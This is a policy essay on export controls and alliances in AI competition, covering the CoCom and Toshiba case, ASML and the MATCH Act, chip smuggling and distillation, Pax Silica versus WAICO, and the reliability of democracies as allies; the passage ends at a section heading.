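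The best-known case of cheating involved submarine propellers. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine obtained its export papers by describing the machines as a simpler type that CoCom did not restrict. The main contract was worth about $17 million.

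CoCom learned of the sale at the end of 1985 from a letter by a man who had worked on it for a trading company. The public learned of it in 1987, after the machines had been running for years. American officials blamed them for quieter Soviet submarines, but the Soviet navy had already begun to reduce noise after the American spy John Walker revealed how well the US Navy could track its boats. It is therefore hard to separate the damage done by the sale from the damage done by espionage.

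The United States kept the embargo and punished the companies. Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and shut both parent companies out of federal contracts for the same period. Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports and hired more inspectors. Punishing the companies worked better than threatening to resume sales, as in the model, because it hurt the cheats without helping the Soviet Union. It depended on Toshiba's need for the American market and on an informant.

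CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet collapse. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia. Neither Wassenaar nor the non-binding Pax Silica framework lets one member veto another's sales, so the United States has had to negotiate controls on chipmaking equipment directly with the countries that make it.

### Chipmaking equipment since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies are the main competitors of American toolmakers, had not yet agreed to do the same. The three governments reached an understanding in early 2023, but Japan's new controls didn't take effect until that July and the Dutch ones until September, and the Dutch toolmaker ASML could deliver some of the affected machines until the end of the year. Chinese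 chipmakers used the time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 49 percent in the first quarter of 2024, although some of those deliveries were old orders and customers elsewhere were buying less.

ASML has never shipped its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. The current argument is about the previous generation, which uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV). Chinese chipmakers can print fairly advanced chips on DUV machines by repeating steps, which takes longer and wastes more chips. The Dutch export controls of 2023 cover only some of these machines.

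American legislators introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) in April 2026 to close that gap. The bill would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. Negotiators have since softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban.

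Far more money is at stake than in Toshiba's contract. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. China provided nearly a third of the company's revenue in 2025 and about a fifth in 2026. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only make Chinese competitors build their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in that argument, but it could still be right. If so, denial would raise the chance in the model that the contest ends without a reward. Anthropic sees little evidence so far that China's push for self-sufficiency threatens the allied lead in chips. It cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But Anthropic also gains from tight controls, and a two-year forecast cannot establish what Chinese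 toolmakers will be able to do in ten years.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the US deciding what the Netherlands can export. Its foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. He also warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The bill is hard to reconcile with Amodei's plan for a coalition, too. He calls MATCH and the AI Overwatch Act, a companion bill on chips, "a good first step", but he also wants each member to keep full authority over its own affairs, and MATCH would take a decision about Dutch exports away from the Netherlands.

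The United States has tried before to force allied companies to follow its trade restrictions. In 1982 Ronald Reagan extended American sanctions to European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months. The United States has more leverage over ASML, because the company's machines depend on American parts, including light sources made in San Diego. It could probably force ASML to comply. But doing so would give the Dutch and the Japanese a reason to design American parts out of their machines, which would remove that leverage.

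Supporters of MATCH can reply that the 150 days are an invitation to agree, and that the voluntary approach has left gaps for three years. American toolmakers that obey strict rules also lose orders to foreign competitors under looser ones, and Congress will not tolerate that forever. In the supporters' view, the Dutch are the ones selling while others hold back.

The outcome is uncertain. Congressional leaders planned to attach MATCH, Overwatch and a third bill to the annual defence budget, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on 3 December 2026. Five days later IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) quoted Senator Ruben Gallego, who thought MATCH was too broad and might be delayed until the following year. He still expected enough support in Congress for further limits on chip technology. Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington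 to argue against MATCH, and Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, had said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

### The leader's own sales to China

The United States has also loosened its own rules. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to fit under earlier limits, then allowed sales again a few months later. That December Donald Trump said he would permit sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still approves H200 sales case by case, although Nvidia has stopped making the chip. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in one recent quarter.

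The case for selling chips is that Chinese developers who build on American chips stay dependent on them, and that every order Nvidia wins deprives Huawei of money it could spend on catching up. The H200 is also a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A government could reasonably sell chips but withhold chipmaking machines, because a shipment of chips provides a fixed amount of compute, while a machine can make new chips for many years.

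Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient, which casts some doubt on the argument about dependence. Even if that argument is right, a Dutch minister who has to explain lost orders at ASML can point out that the American government was ready to take a share of Nvidia's sales to the same customers. A similar problem arose in the 1970s, when the United States wanted the strictest embargo but also asked for the most exceptions.

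The AI Overwatch Act would make it harder for a president to loosen chip controls. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. That would make American restraint more believable to allies, though 18 months is short for a government deciding whether to give up a market permanently. Companies can also get such controls dropped, as Nvidia did in 2025 when it lobbied, with White House support, to have a similar measure removed from the defence budget.

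### Smuggled and rented chips

Even when governments keep their promises to deny technology to rivals, companies can get round them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He maintained that his company had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

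The case that prompted the hearing concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire recounts in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singaporean entity took ownership of it. Three weeks before the change of ownership, Washington had banned sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers and finished the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips, which suppliers could ship without a licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang testified that he had not known at the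 time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and nobody has yet established how many reached China.

A Chinese company can also use a restricted chip without importing it. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This was legal for years because American controls covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

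On 16 November 2026 the American government issued rules that prohibit Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips they are barred from buying. Exporters now also need a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Chip Security Act, the third bill before Congress, would require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips abroad, and Nvidia says it will make some foreign cloud customers install software that can track its processors. Measures like these raise the chance of detection, which matters more the sooner members expect the contest to end. But they could not undo the Megaspeed purchases, and a model already trained on diverted chips remains useful after inspectors find the chips.

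### Capability that leaks through models

Even if chip controls worked perfectly, a rival could still learn from the coalition's models. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on worked examples of good reasoning from a stronger "teacher" model, which would otherwise be very expensive to produce. Any paying customer of the teacher model can obtain these examples, so the developer does not need its weights. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have collected such outputs on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

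Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, blames distillation for much of the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models, which fell on one popular leaderboard from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in 2026. To illustrate the savings, he compares a 2023 Stanford project that cost $600 with Meta's Llama model, which cost $82,000 to train. The comparison exaggerates what distillation can do, because the Stanford team started with the already trained Llama and spent the $600 on teaching it to follow instructions, using answers from an OpenAI model. A developer still needs a good base model and the compute to train it. The leaderboard also doesn't show how much of the narrowing came from distillation rather than smuggled chips or the skill of Chinese researchers.

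Distillation is difficult to police because AI companies make money by letting as many people as possible use their models. Each company can also leave customer vetting to the others, and one careless company can undo the rest's caution. Anthropic wants a law that clearly prohibits distillation attacks and lets companies share information about them. Elbaum proposes giving the Pentagon exclusive use of important new capabilities before their public release. That would lengthen the military's head start, but rivals could start copying them as soon as ordinary customers gained access.

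Open-weight releases leak more technology, and they do so legally. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, modify and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back. By 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a version of Llama for military use, against Meta's terms. Such a release helps a rival only if the model is better than what the rival already has, and Chinese laboratories publish strong open-weight models of their own. The coalition could ban its members from publishing their best models, but that would leave customers in much of the world to choose Chinese ones.

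Chip controls still limit what a rival can do with a copied model. A laboratory may need only modest compute to imitate a capability, but running the copied model for millions of users, or across an army, takes far more.

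## Who may join, and the states that refuse to choose

A coalition that wants to keep chips from a rival needs the help of every country that can make, ship or host them. It also needs minerals from many more countries to make its own chips. The United States has been gathering these countries in the Pax Silica framework. Governments have joined quickly, partly because membership requires them to do very little and is open to non-democracies.

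### What Pax Silica's members have promised

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists them as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The full text, which appears in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, consists of intentions that governments could sign without changing anything they do. Signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the technologies behind the AI economy. They also intend to cooperate on investment security and seek to build data centres and networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The declaration does not name China.

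The real commitments are in separate agreements between Washington and each partner. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* calls this arrangement hub-and-spoke. Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results so far, among them a training programme with Stanford University and a pilot project to modernise Panama's ports and customs. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* treats the declaration mainly as a signal, because it added no chip policies to those the United States already had.

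By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories. Nine of them, including Germany, the Netherlands, Chile, Kazakhstan and the European Commission on behalf of the EU, joined at a summit in June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) lists Taiwan, the main maker of advanced chips, as only an observer, along with Canada and Estonia, but Bean counts Taiwan as a member.

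Japan's foreign ministry describes the participants as like-minded countries. They may agree about supply chains, but hereditary monarchs rule two of them, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Another participant, Kazakhstan, has never held a national election that international observers judged free and fair. Unlike Amodei's proposal, the declaration has no clause against AI-powered repression, and it does not mention democracy.

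The Emirates bring money and energy for data centres. They also offer a way to track chips, which the democracies have been slow to provide. *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (Middle East AI News, 2026) describes a proposal by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, for a system that would continuously show where the company's American chips are and who is using them. If the system worked, the coalition could detect a diverted chip more easily in the Emirates, an autocracy, than in a democracy without such a system. It would not stop the Emirati government from using those chips to watch its own population.

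At the June summit, 35 countries signed a looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement. They promised to favour innovation when regulating AI, cooperate on energy and minerals research, and explore exporting AI technology together. Bahrain signed the statement without joining Pax Silica. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That commitment will be hard to combine with the mandatory testing and shared safety rules that Amodei wants.

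Pax Silica has almost none of the features of a military alliance. Its declaration contains no promise to help a member under attack and provides for no joint planning, weapons production or command. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the NATO members have separate defence treaties with the United States. Kazakhstan belongs to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia.

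### China's alternative

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) presents WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body for cooperation on AI and its global governance. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

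Xi Jinping has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and new centres for applying AI, run with regional bodies such as the African Union (IANS, *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics*, 2026). He also promotes Chinese open-weight models as a cheaper alternative for countries that cannot afford the leading proprietary ones. But Azattyq Asia notes that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its most advanced models. China's partners therefore worry, as America's do, that they will be denied access to the best systems.

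WAICO is more formal than Pax Silica, with a founding treaty and a headquarters, but its known obligations are just as light. A country can therefore belong to both groups without breaking a specific promise to either. *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) points out that Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO treaty mentions no commitments on data sharing, access to compute, government purchasing or controlled technology.

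### The draft letter and Kazakhstan's two memberships

On 14 August 2026 Reuters revealed that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not combine membership of Pax Silica with membership of a competing framework (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*). "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the department wrote, again without naming China. It refused to comment on the leak. China's embassy in Washington told the Americans to stop sowing discord.

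The draft was undated, and no public evidence emerged in the following weeks that Washington had sent it. Azattyq Asia still described it as unsent on 7 September. Three days later, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) found no sign that Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both groups, had received such a demand or was reconsidering either membership. Washington may have applied the pressure privately. Azattyq Asia cites a regional news site's report that Paul Kapur, the American assistant secretary of state for the region, visited Astana in late August and complained about Kazakhstan's part in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. Soon afterwards, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told China's Xinhua news agency that AI should not become an instrument of geopolitical pressure, and that his approach was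 in line with Beijing's.

The same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed both agreements, three weeks apart. Kazakhstan calls its foreign policy multi-vector, meaning that it seeks useful relations with competing powers without tying itself exclusively to any of them. It borders both Russia and China. It mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of what American civilian reactor operators received. China is a major investor in Kazakhstan. When Tokayev visited Shanghai in July, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value of over $15 billion, some of them involving Huawei and a planned data-centre complex.

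American officials had earlier left room for this. Asked in January about countries close to China, including Kazakhstan, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, distinguished minerals from chipmaking and said that some issues were more sensitive than others. China might learn about the coalition's chips from a data centre that housed American processors next to Huawei's equipment, but it would learn nothing about them from uranium sales.

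### When it pays to hedge

Political scientists describe three ways a weaker state can respond to powerful ones. Balancing means joining other states against the most threatening power. Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger or more threatening power, for safety or a share of the gains. Hedging means keeping ties with both sides to avoid depending on either.

Stephen Walt's study of Middle Eastern alliances, *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), found balancing far more common than bandwagoning. Balancing makes sense for a state, such as Japan, that has a clear enemy and can count on allies to help in time. A weak state next to a great power, with no ally able to reach it, has more reason to bandwagon. Hedging suits a state that does not know which side will prevail, provided both sides tolerate it.

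In a simple example, a middle power gains 10 by aligning only with the side that prevails and 0 by aligning only with the loser. Hedging brings 6 either way. China can also punish a neighbour that sides wholly with the coalition, reducing its payoff by 2. If the neighbour thinks the coalition will prevail with probability *p*, siding with the coalition is worth 10*p* − 2 and siding with China is worth 10(1 − *p*). If the leader then cuts hedgers off from some benefits, hedging is worth only 4.

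| Neighbour's estimate that the coalition prevails | Best choice if hedging is worth 6 | Best choice if hedging is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | China | China |
| 40–60% | Hedge | China |
| 60–80% | Hedge | Coalition |
| Above 80% | Coalition | Coalition |

The ultimatum ends hedging, but not every hedging country joins the coalition. A country that gives the coalition a 55 percent chance of winning still chooses China because of the punishment. The leader would do better to issue such an ultimatum once its lead is obvious, or to offer threatened members protection first.

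John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, took a similar risk in 1956. Egypt had been buying Soviet-bloc arms while negotiating for American money to build the Aswan High Dam, and had just recognised Communist China. Dulles withdrew the offer, partly for these reasons and partly for others, including opposition in Congress. A week later Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, and the Soviet Union went on to finance the dam. Dulles lost influence over a country that had been willing to deal with both sides.

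American officials have a reasonable case for insisting that partners choose between the US and China. A member that shares research or hosts advanced chips could pass secrets to China, and if Kazakhstan can work with both sides without penalty, others may copy it. One official told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways" (bne IntelliNews, *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances*, 2026). Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, argues that countries are managing their dependencies at each layer of the technology rather than choosing sides. A government might sell minerals to both countries, buy American chips and run Chinese models on them.

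Amodei's plan relies on bandwagoning, since each new member is supposed to make staying outside less attractive. That works well while the coalition's lead is growing. If Chinese models caught up, members that joined to be on the winning side would start to leave, while those that joined out of fear of China would have more reason to stay.

### Splitting a coalition one member at a time

A rival can try to break up a group with a wedge strategy, rewarding or punishing individual members to separate them from the rest. The political scientist Timothy Crawford argues that rewards usually work better, because threats push the target towards its partners for protection. In 1905 Germany tried to split the original Entente Cordiale with a threat, challenging France's position in Morocco in the hope of showing that Britain's friendship was worthless. But Britain backed France, and the two countries'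 armies began planning together.

China has more leverage than Germany had. Chips, motors and missiles all depend on rare earths, and China produced almost 70 percent of the world's supply in 2025, according to Azattyq Asia. Export licences are well suited to dividing a coalition, because officials can approve one country's orders and delay another's.

Beijing's record with this kind of pressure is mixed. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China blocked or taxed its coal, barley, wine and other exports. Coal producers in two friendly countries, the United States and Canada, took over some of the lost sales. Australia nonetheless joined AUKUS the next year, and China later lifted nearly all the restrictions. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response.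 China discouraged tourists from visiting Japan, stopped buying its seafood and then restricted exports of goods with military uses. Takaichi did not withdraw the remark, and Japan signed the Pax Silica Declaration during the dispute.

Chinese pressure has worked better when the demand was narrower. In 2017, after a Chinese boycott over an American missile-defence system, South Korea kept the system but indicated that it would not accept more of them or join a three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. The Dutch government also backed down after taking control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, in 2025. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, which left carmakers short of basic chips. China eased the ban after Trump and Xi met in October, and the Dutch suspended their order in November, though they still joined Pax Silica seven months later.

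None of these governments left its alliance with the United States. But all four already had American defence treaties, so their resistance is weak evidence of what Kazakhstan or Chile would do. The record also does not include governments that quietly stayed out of a group because they feared punishment.

The leader can be the target too. At the same October meeting, China agreed to suspend sweeping new controls on rare earths for a year. In return, the United States suspended, among other things, a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. America's allies also benefited from the truce but had no part in deciding what the United States gave up for it.

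### A small group or a large one

More members give a rival more targets. If each member independently has a 95 percent chance of resisting Chinese pressure in a given year, the chance that at least one gives way that year is about 30 percent with the seven founders of Pax Silica and about 72 percent with 25 members.

How much a member's breach matters depends on what the member controls. Dutch sales of the most advanced lithography machines could undo everyone else's restraint, while a breach by Greece might hardly matter. With minerals, by contrast, each additional supplier makes the coalition less dependent on the others. If Chile stopped selling lithium, Australia and Argentina could cover part of the loss. The coalition would be worse off if it refused to buy from WAICO members, which include Indonesia, the largest nickel producer.

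There is a case for a small inner group that agrees strict rules on chips and models, and a larger outer group that trades minerals and energy on easier terms. Zelikow and colleagues propose this structure, and Helberg's January remarks suggest a similar one. The August draft would instead apply one rule to all 35 countries, whether they make chip tools or export copper.

The inner group's members would still have to agree. The countries that matter most for advanced chips are all democracies, which helps, but the dispute over ASML shows that even they can disagree sharply. Separate agreements with Washington avoid the need for unanimous approval and let the United States change one ally's terms without asking the rest.

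### Whether an exclusive club can govern worldwide risks

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, accepts Amodei's account of the dangers but objects to the coalition as a way of governing them. He points out that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their governments were members, as would an AI system that escaped control. Inspectors would need access to dangerous systems wherever they are, including in rival states, and governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Ryan would begin with a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI and give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards. He acknowledges that verification is hard. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after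 years of negotiation.

One reply is that Amodei intends the coalition to grow. The Nuclear Suppliers Group offers some precedent. Seven countries formed it in 1975 to control exports that could help others build nuclear weapons, and it now has 48 members. But that group included the Soviet Union from the start, whereas China would have to give up AI-powered repression before it could join Amodei's coalition, which would mean changing how the Communist Party governs. So even if the coalition promises to admit anyone who meets its standards, Beijing would not have a say in safety rules any time soon.

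Ryan's own nuclear comparison suggests another reply. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty while leading hostile alliances. A coalition of democracies could likewise negotiate with China over biological weapons or loss of control while keeping it out of the chip club. Ryan's objection is strongest against a coalition that replaces wider institutions. But even if the coalition worked alongside them, the states it asked to open their laboratories might take its inspectors for spies, because they would know that it was also seeking military superiority over them.

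### Middle powers that organise by themselves

Other proposals start from the interests of countries that neither lead the coalition nor want to join China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should act together, because those that negotiate alone with a great power end up accepting what it offers. On AI, he wanted Canada to work with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that as a group they could keep a real choice over the technology they use. The EU is already trying to cooperate with the coalition and stay independent. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration shortly after adopting a package of measures for "technological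 sovereignty", and its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), presents the two as compatible.

In the earlier burden-sharing example, the two allies would pay up to about 13.9 between them for access to the coalition's effort if each faced the leader separately. If they refused together, they could produce 5 units between them and share a net benefit of about 3.0. Access would bring them 13.5, so the most they would jointly pay is 10.5, about a quarter less. A tolerable alternative would be enough to get this discount, even if it did not match the leader's model. If they also supplied something the leader could not replace, such as lithography machines, they could ask for more.

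The leader would have good reason to split up the two allies. Suppose they agreed to share the 10.5 in proportion to their benefits, with the middling ally paying 6.3 and the small one 4.2. The leader could offer the small ally separate access for 4. If it accepted, the middling ally would again be on its own and willing to pay up to 7.8, so the leader could collect up to 11.8. Washington's preference for separate agreements gives it plenty of chances to make such offers.

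## Whether democracies keep their promises to allies

An ally that accepts a separate offer from the United States gives up money, machines or exports now in return for protection and AI access later. The offer is worth little if the next American government can ignore it. Many political scientists have argued that democracies keep such promises more reliably than other states, which would be a good reason to form the coalition from democracies.

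### Why a democracy might keep its word

If a president pledges to defend an ally and then backs out, opponents can call it a humiliation and voters can remove the president. Political scientists call this domestic penalty an audience cost, and it depends on the public caring about the promise. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes an experiment in the United States, Britain, India, Brazil, Russia and China. Participants read about an invasion of an unnamed country. The scenarios varied in whether the victim was an ally, whether it was a democracy, what was at stake and the cost of intervening. A formal alliance affected support for sending troops. This supports the argument only modestly, because backing a war is different from punishing a leader who stays out of one, and not all the participants lived in democracies.

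Institutions can slow a reversal. A 2023 law bars American presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. No such law protected Taiwan's defence treaty with the United States in 1978, when Jimmy Carter announced, without asking the Senate, that he would end it. Members of Congress sued to stop him, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case. Congress could only limit the damage by passing a law that kept American arms sales to Taiwan going.

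Open politics also gives allies some warning. Their diplomats can read bills, watch hearings and talk to the opposition, so a democracy has trouble hiding an intention to break a promise.

The pressures that make democracies keep their promises are weaker for an AI coalition than for a defence treaty. American voters would notice if their government failed to defend Japan, but few would notice if a ministry in Tokyo received a new model six months late. Much of the coalition's work would also be secret. Pax Silica is non-binding, and a president can change chip licences without the Senate's approval.

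### What two centuries of alliances show

Statistical studies in the 1980s found that states joined their allies' wars only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many of those states had never promised to fight. Some treaties only oblige members to consult one another or stay neutral, and others cover only certain enemies. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for Norway's defence research institute, gives the example of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. The United States had to act only against communist aggression, so the treaty did not oblige it to help Pakistan against India in 1971. When Leeds and her colleagues compared what states did with what they had promised, they found that alliances were reliable 74.5 percent of the time between 1816 and 1945.

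In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) then tried to explain the failures, using data for 1816 to 1944. States were more likely to break a promise if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they made it. Non-democracies and major powers were also more likely to break their promises, which Leeds attributes to their suffering less for doing so. The coalition's leader, the United States, is both a democracy and a major power, so these last two findings point in opposite directions. The finding about changes in power is more worrying, because the coalition's purpose is to make its leader much more powerful than it was when the allies joined.

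In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found, by contrast, that democracies were less likely than other states to intervene on behalf of their allies. An alliance brings its benefits early, by deterring enemies, but its main burden comes later, if war breaks out. By then the majority that wanted the alliance may have dissolved, and the voters who would have to fight may see little benefit in doing so.

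The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Among alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003, those between democracies were more likely to require consultation instead of fighting, and their defence pacts were more likely to limit when members had to help. A democracy that stays out of an ally's war may therefore be keeping a narrow promise, which helps its record but does little for the ally.

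The record looks much worse after 1945. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) extended the data to 2003 and found that states fulfilled 50 percent of all alliance commitments and 41 percent of those in defence pacts. The figures Storm reports imply that states honoured 36 of 59 defence commitments before 1945, or 61 percent, and 6 of 43 afterwards, or 14 percent. By this count the United States failed to honour its commitments all five times they were tested.

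In a newer study, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) find that over two hundred years, allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in wars. They too find lower reliability after 1945, particularly in alliances with many members, but trace that result to a small number of closely related cases. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's list has the same problem, since the Arab League accounts for seven of the violations and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 for three more.

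### Why the American record looks so bad

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as helping its ally only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. In August 1958 China began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, islands just off its coast that Taiwan controlled. The United States supplied howitzers and the Sidewinder missiles that Taiwanese pilots used to shoot down Chinese fighters, and American ships escorted supply convoys. Taiwan kept the islands. Its treaty with the United States said only that each side would "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". The United States had arguably done that, but Berkemeier and Fuhrmann recorded a violation because American forces did not join the fighting.

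Two more of the five American failures come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without attacking the other. The remaining two are the earlier Taiwan crisis of 1954–55 and the 1971 war involving Pakistan, with which the United States had a separate agreement.

NATO is not among the tests, which include only wars between states. Its members have invoked their mutual-defence clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Wars tested 53 percent of active defence alliances before 1945 but only 19 percent afterwards.

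The untested alliances may well be the reliable ones, because rivals prefer to attack countries whose allies look unlikely to help. Suppose that out of 100 alliances, 80 are strong and would keep their promises 95 percent of the time, and 20 are weak and would keep them 30 percent of the time, for an average of 82 percent. If rivals attack one in twenty of the strong alliances and half of the weak ones, they test 4 strong and 10 weak ones. A researcher who studies those 14 wars would find, on average, that allies helped in only 49 percent of them.

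States also choose which promises to make. Suppose every state, democratic or not, keeps 90 percent of its easy promises and 50 percent of its hard ones. If three-quarters of democracies' promises are easy but only a quarter of autocracies' are, democracies will keep 80 percent and autocracies 60 percent, although neither is more honest. A promise to share the most powerful AI during a crisis would be a hard one, so a good record on easy promises is weak evidence that a state would keep it.

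Nieman and Gibler, two political scientists, argue that democracies owe much of their reputation for keeping promises to geography. Democracies cluster in peaceful regions, where wars seldom test their promises. After accounting for this, they find that democracies are no more reliable than other states, and that allies in dangerous regions are the most likely to let one another down. They cite France, which abandoned Czechoslovakia to Hitler in 1938. The countries that most need the coalition's promises, such as Taiwan and Japan, are in the kind of region where allies most often break them.

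### When a new government inherits the promise

Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, argue that a new leader may change foreign policy if brought to power by different groups in society than those that supported the previous leader. For example, a president who depends on exporters has different reasons to keep an embargo than a president who depends on voters worried about China.

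Democracies change leaders often, but in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, a study of alliances between 1919 and 1989, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) found no clear sign that a new leader with different supporters made a democracy more likely to end an alliance early. In non-democracies, such changes did make an early end more likely. The difference is probably because democratic leaders must work through legislatures and courts, and have to win over more of the public.

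Those restraints protect ratified treaties better than they protect a president's own agreements. In June 2024 Joe Biden signed a ten-year security agreement with Ukraine that covered military aid and intelligence sharing, but the Senate never voted on it. In March 2025, about six weeks after taking office, Donald Trump suspended the aid and intelligence sharing to push Ukraine towards negotiations. He restored them about a week later. Like Ukraine, several members of Pax Silica are not US treaty allies.

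The AUKUS pact between Australia, Britain and the United States has survived a change of governing party in all three countries since it was announced in 2021, though the Pentagon spent part of 2025 reviewing it. Its submarine contracts give shipyards and their workers in each country a reason to defend it whoever wins an election. An AI coalition could copy this by spreading factories and data centres among its members, but residents who blame data centres for their electricity bills may vote against politicians who support the coalition.

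### Who would enforce a ban on AI-powered repression

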